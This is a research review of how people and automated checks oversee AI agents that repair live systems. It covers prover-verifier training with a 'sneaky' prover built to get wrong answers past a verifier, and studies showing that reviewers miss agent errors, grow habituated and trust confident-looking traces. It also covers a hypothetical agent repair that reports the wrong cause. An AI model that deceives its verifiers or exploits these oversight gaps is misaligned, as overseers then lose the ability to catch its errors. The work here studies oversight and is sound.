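Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI using school mathematics problems. They call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check.

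OpenAI researchers trained a model only to reach correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI reported that these people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

The alternative was a game with three roles. A helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that a verifier will accept. A misleading prover, which the researchers call "sneaky", tries to get wrong solutions accepted. The verifier is a smaller model that scores how convincing each solution is. One language model plays both provers, and the prompt sets which role it takes.

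In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original model and from provers in earlier rounds. They then train the provers against the new verifier. As the rounds continue, the verifier sees subtler mistakes, and the misleading prover generally needs more training to fool it.

The provers' reward depends on both correctness and the verifier's score. The researchers subtract the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem, which gives a relative score s. When s is above zero, the helpful prover receives s for a correct solution and −s for a wrong one, and the misleading prover receives the opposite. When s is zero or less, either prover receives −1. With invented scores, the rewards would be:

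| Solution | Relative score s | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the misleading role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but very convincing | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Correct and convincing | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses the most reward for a convincing mistake, but it also loses reward for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing.

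The ideal result would meet two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Real models can only approximate these conditions, and the researchers could not prove soundness with the attacks they tried.

Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier the same size as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the misleading prover could more easily anticipate its mistakes.

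Training against a small model also helped people judge the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's, and more of them were correct. People also became worse at spotting the misleading prover's mistakes, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If it holds, the same training could produce a model good at deceiving reviewers, so developers would need to control access to the misleading prover.

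The more legible model was less accurate, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts Kirchner's helpful prover at 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. If repairs showed a similar loss, an operations team would have to decide whether clearer explanations were worth it.

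Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by training for the two goals separately. They first trained a solver for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. In their tests on school mathematics, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate. Their version of the original method was 22.3% accurate. They suggest that part of this difference may come from not letting the original prover reason before it writes its proof. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

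Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, which it did 99.8% of the time. Reaching the same answer is a much weaker condition than giving the solver's real reasons. It may be enough for mathematics, because a reader can judge a proof without knowing how anyone found it. For repairs, such a translation could help engineers check why a change worked, but it would not show why the agent made it. Kirchner and colleagues also treat explaining a model's reasoning as a separate goal from producing a solution that people can verify.

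*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to conversations in which a person questions a model before accepting its claim. It allows for the person misjudging a check and for an honest model failing to answer a fair question. This setting is closer to an engineer reviewing an agent's report, but it still involves checking claims rather than actions. None of these three studies trained an agent to make its changes to a running system easier to check.

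Extending the training to repairs would be difficult because a live incident, unlike a mathematics problem, usually has no known answer. Test systems with planted faults, such as SREGym, could supply some of the missing answers. But if the trainers counted a repair as correct whenever the alert cleared, the verifier would learn to accept version A's claim to have fixed the connection shortage.

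## Whether people who review agent actions catch the errors

A log or an explanation protects a system only if its reader notices the agent's errors. At autonomy level L2, an engineer must notice them before she approves the change. Overreliance means accepting automated output that is wrong. Most of the evidence on overreliance comes from web browsing, coding and simpler decisions, so it applies to incident response only by analogy.

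### What people missed in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research on whether people can find an agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, controls a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

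In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the plan or take over the browser, but the result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task, and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

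Many of the mistakes were small. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. An engineer who reads "Set replicas to 12" without checking how many replicas are running takes the same risk.

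Participants found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Some saw a warning sign and carried on anyway. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it.

People skim because reading a full trace takes too long. A hypothetical repair with 300 steps, at 20 seconds per step, would take 100 minutes to read. Participants in the third Microsoft study spent just under four minutes on each result, enough to read about 12 steps at that speed.

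### Shorter summaries and a new interface

For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether each result was correct.

| Design | What the reviewer sees | Accuracy on wrong results | Accuracy on correct results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
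| Citation | A written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

An assumption is a choice that affects the result but would have been hard to specify in advance, such as leaving guest tickets out of a museum membership. Participants liked seeing these choices, and some used them to find errors. But they had trouble connecting the specification to what the agent had done, and went back to the full trace more often than with the other designs. Each design had its own three tasks, so some of the differences in accuracy may come from the tasks.

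The final interface put the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the original display, and half of the results were wrong.

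| Measure | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when the reviewer caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the reviewer missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. For the time taken, the difference is 229.63 − 270.79 = −41.16 seconds, and the pooled standard deviation is about 61.7 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

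The intervals are wide because the study was small. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have helped people find errors faster. Across all judgements, right and wrong, people were only 12 seconds faster with it.

Accuracy rose by only two judgements out of 48 with the new display. The published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The improvement came entirely from reviewers mistakenly rejecting two fewer correct results.

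The new interface's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a result had an average confidence of 5.05 when it was correct and 3.64 when it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning of an error. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have helped a manager decide which results to check again.

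These conditions differ from incident response. Many participants redid the task in the browser, which an engineer can't do with a repair that has already changed the system. Half of the results were wrong, whereas an engineer may approve dozens of good repairs before seeing a bad one, and could be less alert by then. But an engineer knows her system much better than the participants knew the websites.

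### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong result, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They compared the agent's steps with what they would have done, and the steps matched. Planning researchers would call such a plan explicable. But a sensible plan can fail if one step is carried out wrongly, and a flowchart of the main actions leaves out the detail that would reveal the failure. This may be why participants judged wrong results least accurately when they had the flowchart.

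Version A of the checkout repair would pass the same kind of inspection. Many engineers would have taken the same steps, and none of the steps looks wrong, because the mistake is in a setting the agent never looked at.

The evidence an agent presents can also reassure people. One participant accepted a wrong result because the interface showed the information they would have relied on. Another pointed out that citations direct a reviewer to the sources the agent used and leave out the sources it ignored. In the third study, participants often checked what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

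Check marks may have added to the false confidence. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever it was described that way in the agent's trace, even if the trace was wrong. For version A, such an interface could show a green check mark beside "Connection shortage fixed", and a busy engineer might not investigate further.

### Earlier experiments on explanations

Researchers had found similar problems with AI systems that make a single prediction. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see how the model calculated its prices were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

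In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. Their tasks included judging whether reviews were positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. The assistant improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether or not it was correct.

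In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. In their experiments, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

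This account fits the Microsoft results fairly well, because the new interface still left participants with a lot to verify. It also suggests that an explanation of a repair is worth having when it is quicker to check than to work out. An engineer can confirm "The last deployment cut the connection limit from 40 to 20" in a minute, while finding that cause herself might take an hour. She has no similarly quick way to check a 300-step trace.

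*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as approving a repair does. Adding a human reviewer can therefore make decisions worse if the reviewer overrules an agent that is usually right, or better if the reviewer knows things the agent doesn't. A company can't tell from the average which of these applies to its own incidents.

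### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which are the agent's requests to run a particular command. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

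The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own systems at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer on call. Anthropic also published these figures to support a change to its product, which since August 2026 has replaced most prompts with an automated check by default. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and a repair like version A, in which every command is acceptable by itself, would presumably be harder to catch.

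Users are much more critical of plans, and reject 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections must reflect changed wishes or taste, but the contrast suggests that people do engage when asked about the work as a whole.

Approval prompts often give users too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, "Set replicas to 12" gives an approver little information about what will depend on the change.

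*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that frequent approval may reflect growing trust but may equally reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. These figures are consistent with habituation but don't prove it, because better code could produce the same trend.

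Experienced users also seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This way of supervising can work for code on a developer's own machine, where most mistakes are easy to undo, but it is riskier on a live service, where a command may affect customers before anyone can interrupt.

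### What a review is worth

Reviewing a repair is worth its cost when:

cost of review < probability of an error × probability of detecting it × loss if nobody detects it

Suppose that 5% of an agent's repairs are wrong, a reviewer detects 40% of the wrong ones, and a wrong repair costs the shop $50,000. A review is then worth an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × $50,000 = $1,000. This assumes that detecting an error avoids the whole loss and that false alarms cost nothing, so it somewhat overstates the value of a review.

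If an engineer's time costs $120 an hour, reading all 300 steps takes 100 minutes and costs $200, well below the $1,000 benefit. The reading is therefore worth doing the next morning. Before the repair, it would extend the outage by 100 minutes, and an outage costing more than $8 a minute would use up the remaining $800. Almost any checkout outage costs more than that, so an engineer approving a change at L2 has time for only a quick look.

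Companies may also overestimate how much a reviewer detects. If the detection rate is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, rather than 40%, the review is worth $340. A quick look at a prompt may still be worthwhile because it costs so little. But a company that counted on 40% would be accepting more risk than it realised, and might let the agent make changes it would otherwise have forbidden.

### When changes outnumber reviewers

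Even good reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double output per engineer with AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the codebase. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

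The company reached its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

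Because the total number of pull requests also grew, the percentages understate the increase in code that no human reviewed. For every 100 pull requests the company produced in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. It later produced roughly 310 in the same amount of time, and about 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before.

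The quality measures stayed steady. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after merging AI-written code. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality and weaken the case that every change needs a human reviewer. He and colleagues caution that these measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. In the checkout example, a count of reversals would not have included version B's repair, because nobody would have reversed it before the next deployment overwrote it.

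Open-source projects show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in AI research and development projects. Pull requests with detectable AI use were typically less likely to have a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per line of code fell for all pull requests, including those with no sign of AI.

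Both studies concern code review, where reviewers are not also dealing with an outage. An agent that repairs systems at night could similarly leave engineers a queue of repairs to review in the morning. At 100 minutes each, five repairs would take more than eight hours to read in full.

### Automated reviewers as a partial answer

Some companies want to remove people from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction forbidding human review of code, which the software company StrongDM gives its agents. Others argue that people must stay accountable at every step. The case for removing people depends largely on how well an automated reviewer performs.

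An automated check can do far better than people on clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the commands in its experiment. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. But the check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Doubling the checkout replicas is none of these, so such a check would probably let version A through.

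Judging whether an agent did the right thing is harder. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentHorizon* with recordings of people, not agents, doing tasks on desktop computers. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the instructions, so the recordings showed competent work that didn't match the instruction. In one, the instruction called for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon.

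On the 528 harder items, the best automated judge was GPT-5.5 running in Codex. It accepted 71.8% of the correct recordings and rejected 90.0% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 80.9%. Each judgement cost about $0.40. On easier items, its balanced accuracy was 92.6%. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, so these figures may understate what automated judges can now do.

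If the same rates held for 1,000 repairs of which 50 were wrong, the judge would give these results:

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong repairs | 45 | 5 |
| 950 correct repairs | 268 | 682 |

For about $400, the judge would reduce the number of repairs engineers have to examine from 1,000 to 313 and let only 5 wrong ones through. But six out of every seven rejections would be false alarms, and engineers who keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss the rejections, as the testers did with permission prompts.

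Judges are particularly weak at identifying side effects, which Lù and colleagues define as cases where the work achieves its goal but an unrequested action causes harm, risk or extra work. The best judge identified such cases as side effects only 24.1% of the time, although it may have rejected others for a different reason. In one recording, the person finished the requested work but also posted an update to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. The 10-second timeout that version A leaves behind is a similar unwanted extra.

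An automated judge also needs a definition of success. When the researchers withheld the instructions, one model accepted 98.9% of the recordings, correct and wrong alike, because they all looked like finished work. A judge told only to "restore checkout" could reasonably accept version B, as could a planner with that goal. Even with a stricter instruction, the judge would need access to both the declared configuration and the running system. A judge built on the same model as the agent might also make the same mistakes, such as misreading extra replicas as a sign of rising demand.

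Anthropic still recommends having people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and much of an operations agent's work consists of such changes. An automated reviewer can reduce the number of repairs an engineer looks at, but she learns nothing about the system from repairs she doesn't see.

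## How teams lose understanding of a system they still maintain

In 1985, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the people who maintain a program hold a theory of it, meaning that they know why it works as it does and what a change would affect. Source code and documentation can't fully express that theory, so a team can keep every file and still lose the ability to change the program safely.

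For the checkout service, the theory includes the reason for the limit of 40 connections per replica. An engineer who knows that reason can see at once what a limit of 20 would do. If an agent repairs the service without her, her theory no longer matches the system. One such gap may never matter, but an agent that handles several incidents a week keeps adding more.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

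*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) builds on Naur's idea and describes a student team that built a software product over a semester. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they had not written down their reasons.

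Storey separates three problems here and calls each one a debt, because the time a team saves now can cost it more later.

| Debt | Where it builds up | What is wrong | What becomes difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code and structure | Shortcuts and poor design | Changing the system |
| Cognitive | People | The team's shared understanding has eroded | Reasoning about a change |
| Intent | Documents, specifications and tests | Goals, limits and reasons are missing or out of date | Knowing what the system is meant to do |

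Cognitive debt belongs to the team as a whole. No single person has to understand the entire system if the team members together understand enough to change it safely. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines the debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their current or future work requires. By this definition, the size of the debt depends on the work. Engineers can go years without needing to know why the connection limit is 40, until someone asks them to move checkout to a smaller database.

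Each debt can increase the others. If nobody has recorded why a system is built the way it is, new team members can't form an accurate picture of it. They then can't write down the reasons for the next person, and they are more likely to make poor changes, which make the code harder to understand and add to the cognitive debt. Storey considers intent the most urgent thing to capture early. A team can clean up messy code at any time, but it may never recover the reason for an unrecorded decision.

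Storey's model is conceptual, and she does not measure how fast any of the debts grow. Some practitioners doubt that cognitive debt is a separate problem. In a February 2026 blog post, Storey responds to commenters who see it as a failure of engineering discipline that clear specifications, careful reviews and good tests would prevent. She agrees in principle, but replies that AI makes new code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to deliberately slow down to keep up with it.

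The commenters have a point about agents, which can follow a rule to record their reasons more consistently than a tired engineer can. But the agent in version A of the checkout repair would have recorded the wrong reason, and even a correct reason doesn't improve the team's understanding until someone reads it.

### Three repairs to the same service

In the checkout example, the debts build up over a few months. Suppose the agent makes the version A repair and reports that demand has outgrown six replicas. The next routine deployment undoes the repair, and checkout fails again.

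For the second repair, the agent searches past incidents and finds that checkout recovered with 12 replicas and a 10-second timeout. It applies both settings and writes them into the declared configuration, so later deployments no longer undo the repair.

Two months later, an engineer is looking for savings. The only recorded reason for the extra replicas is higher demand. She checks the traffic, finds that it hasn't grown, and removes four of the twelve replicas. The remaining eight allow 20 connections each, or 160 in total, and checkout goes down. In the third repair, the agent sees that all 160 connections are in use, raises the limit to 30 per replica, and again updates the files.

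| Moment | Running system | Connections available (200 needed) | Declared configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first fault | 6 × 40, timeout 2 s | 240 | The same |
| After the first repair | 12 × 20, timeout 10 s | 240 | 6 × 20, timeout 2 s |
| After the next deployment | 6 × 20, timeout 2 s | 120 | The same |
| After the second repair | 12 × 20, timeout 10 s | 240 | The same |
| After the engineer's saving | 8 × 20, timeout 10 s | 160 | The same |
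| After the third repair | 8 × 30, timeout 10 s | 240 | The same |

Checkout ends with the same 240 connections it started with, and the files match the running system. But nobody chose 8, 30 or 10 as part of a design. The 8 comes from a mistaken saving, the 30 makes up for the 8, and the 10-second timeout comes from an attempted fix that barely helped. An engineer who wants to shorten the timeout would have to reconstruct three incidents to find out whether anything depends on it.

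The second repair removed the configuration drift but made the missing reason harder to notice, because a value in a version-controlled file looks like a decision. In Storey's terms, the leftover timeout is technical debt, and the lack of a true reason for the replicas is intent debt. The engineer's false belief about demand is cognitive debt, which led directly to the third outage. Storey considers it a reliable sign of cognitive debt when a change has an unexpected result, as it did here.

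The engineer was careful. She looked for a recorded reason, found one and checked it against the traffic. She might have been more cautious if she had found none.

### Finding planted errors in self-written and generated code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether programmers understand code less well when a language model helps them produce it. Their 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), so the study largely compared each person's results across conditions.

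The researchers used three small Java tasks: removing the final line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant coded one task alone, coded another with a chat model, and only read the description of the remaining one. The pairing of tasks and conditions varied between participants, as did the order. The researchers initially said they were studying code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would study the code harder than usual. Participants' code had to pass a set of tests before they could move on.

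The researchers then planted errors, such as a number changed by one or a reversed condition, in three programs and asked participants to find them. Participants had written the first program themselves and produced the second with the model. The third was a ready-made solution they had not seen, for the task they had only read about. The first two programs had four errors each, and the third had five.

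| Measure | Self-written | Generated with the model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found, simple average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per error found, statistical model | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The first two rows show the headline results. Participants finished searching self-written code 20% faster than generated code and found 11% more of the errors. Each program had four errors, so the second difference is about a third of an error per person.

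Oertel and colleagues did not test either of these differences for statistical significance. They tested seconds per error found, which combines speed and success, using a model that accounted for task, order and participant experience. All three conditions differed significantly on this measure. Participants needed 21.7% less time per error in self-written code than in generated code (p = 0.043), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be very small or fairly large.

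The difference between generated and unseen code is much clearer. Participants needed 52.3% less time per error in code they had produced with the model than in unseen code (p < 0.001). They seem to have learned a good deal about the code by writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them together. The paper says at one point that errors took 268% longer to find in self-written code than in unseen code, but this reverses the comparison. Errors in unseen code took about 2.7 times as long to find.

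On these tasks, participants took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds to write a program with the model and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. The ten minutes or so they saved far exceeded the extra 30 seconds they later spent searching because they understood the code less well. But they missed 20% of the errors in generated code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and a missed error in a live service can easily take up more than ten minutes.

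Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they had recognised 59.3% of the errors they found in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in generated code. The paper acknowledges that the study may have measured recall as well as comprehension. Recall is also useful for maintenance, because an engineer who remembers that the connection limit was 40 will notice a limit of 20 without working anything out.

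The experiment can show only a limited amount about larger systems, because each program was a single short method and participants searched for errors soon after writing it. The model was also weak by current standards. It was a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, run on the researchers' own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off, and it got the grading task wrong on the first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials. Participants may have learned from correcting it. A stronger model might leave people with less to do and so less understanding of the code, although Oertel and colleagues note that its code might be closer to what developers expect and therefore easier to follow.

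Participants were only partly aware of the difference. Of the 33 with usable ratings, 18 rated their understanding of both programs equally, 12 rated it higher for their own code and 3 rated it higher for the generated code. They also didn't make up for weaker understanding with more checking. In the screen recordings, 25 participants ran the test suite on their own code and 27 on the generated code.

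### Mixed results in other experiments

Four other experiments covered related questions. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared students using a coding agent with students using a restricted chatbot. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) studied changes to an existing application with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Shen and Tamkin studied developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, and Alakmeh and colleagues studied how developers' reliance on AI relates to their comprehension. The results for the last two come from summaries by Oertel and colleagues.

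| Study | Participants | Comparison | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Learning a library with or without AI | Lower with AI |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | A coding agent or a restricted chatbot | Much lower with the agent |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | Changing an existing application with and without Copilot | No significant difference |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | Programming with or without AI | No major difference overall |

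Balepur and colleagues found the largest effect. Their students had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the snippets of it included in the questions. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a large effect.

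The questions covered what the code contained, what a part of it was for, and how the website would behave if someone changed that part. The agent group did worse on every type of question except the last. Maintenance depends most directly on predicting the effect of a change, so this exception weakens the case that using an agent harms maintenance.

The students also had to add features to their own programs, all using the restricted chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better because they started with more complete programs, but the advantage reversed when the researchers accounted for the quality of the first program. The agent's better code roughly made up for the students' weaker understanding, at least for the next change. It is unknown whether it would still do so after ten changes.

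Qiao and colleagues studied a task closer to maintenance work. They had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. Copilot roughly halved the time for the first part of the task, and the students passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2. Their comprehension scores were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

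A study of 15 people can miss a moderate effect, so the result doesn't show that Copilot is harmless. The students used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which should have raised their second score, but it didn't rise. The safest conclusion is that the students completed far more work with Copilot without understanding the application any better.

Alakmeh and colleagues found no major gap, on average, between the AI and non-AI conditions. But developers who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and they struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned to a new task.

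The experiments suggest that people can finish more work with AI without gaining a matching understanding of that work, and that they sometimes understand it less well than they would have without AI. How much understanding they lose varies with what the AI does for them and how they use it.

### Habits that went with better understanding

In Qiao and colleagues' study, students with higher comprehension scores went from writing code to reading it an average of 10.8 times in the Copilot session, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring students. The lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time looking at Copilot's responses, while the higher-scoring students spent 8%.

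Balepur and colleagues saw a similar pattern in how their agent users accepted edits. The figures come from small groups that overlap, because one student could use several methods.

| How students handled the agent's edits | Students | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 62% |
| Rejected or manually changed the edits | 15 | 66% |
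| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 78% |

The students who reviewed each file already had somewhat better web programming skills, so reviewing may not have caused their higher scores. They still scored below the average of the chatbot group, who had written most of their own code. How students prompted the agent also seemed to matter. Those who translated the requirements into technical terms before asking for help averaged 74%, compared with 65% for those who pasted the requirements in.

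Asking for explanations did not clearly help. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%. A tool built to explain code may do better. *TARS* (2026) describes an AI assistant that explains code inside the programmer's editor and adapts to its user. In a study of 18 people, it sped up comprehension and reduced mental effort. This result shows that AI can support understanding, but most operations agents are built to restore a service rather than to explain code.

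People may also remember more when they expect to need the information later. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants, in which people who relied on an external aid did better at the immediate task but worse on a surprise memory test. When the researchers warned participants about the test, the loss almost disappeared. Engineers might likewise retain more about an agent's repairs if they knew they would have to explain them to a colleague, but these experiments didn't test that.

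### What practitioners report

Practitioners describe teams that know they are falling behind in reading changes to their code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations and a survey of another 80. All of them build software engineering agents, and most of the interviewees also use such agents in their own work. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them.

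When a bug appears in code they can't follow, some developers now hand the code back to an agent to find and fix the bug, then run regression tests to check that features that worked before still work. Lyu and colleagues say this works around the developers' lack of understanding without restoring it. In their survey, 54% of respondents rated this practice effective, the lowest share for any of the twelve practices.

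Regression tests would not have protected checkout. They could confirm that customers can still pay after the second repair, but they don't record why there are 12 replicas. The engineer's change might even have passed them, since 160 connections are plenty for a test with little traffic.

Handing the work back also assumes that the agent can find what the team has forgotten. One interviewee pointed out that developers pass on some knowledge by word of mouth, and that a model has no way to ask for it. If the engineers no longer know the reason for a setting and it isn't in the files, the agent has to guess, and its guess may be recorded as the reason.

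Another interviewee proposed keeping the specifications, tests and infrastructure needed to regenerate the software, and treating each version of the code as disposable. In the survey, 67% rated this approach effective. It would reduce the need to understand old code, but would make intent debt more dangerous. For example, a checkout service regenerated from a specification that calls for 20 connections per replica would still have the original fault.

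Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and other practitioner sources published between February 2025 and September 2026. Many of the writers say that cognitive debt stays hidden while the code works and the tests pass, until someone has to change the system or deal with an incident. One describes a ten-minute fix turning into a four-hour investigation because nobody understood the system anymore. Others report that engineers avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, or that a few people end up doing all the difficult work.

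The debt may also be self-reinforcing. Storey distinguishes delegating a defined task, such as checking spelling, from "cognitive surrender", where people accept an AI's output with little scrutiny. She cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that surrender raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong. Tavantzis and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future research, that the debt could also lead to surrender. Developers who have lost track of their system would be unable to judge the AI's decisions, so they would accept more of them and understand the system even less.

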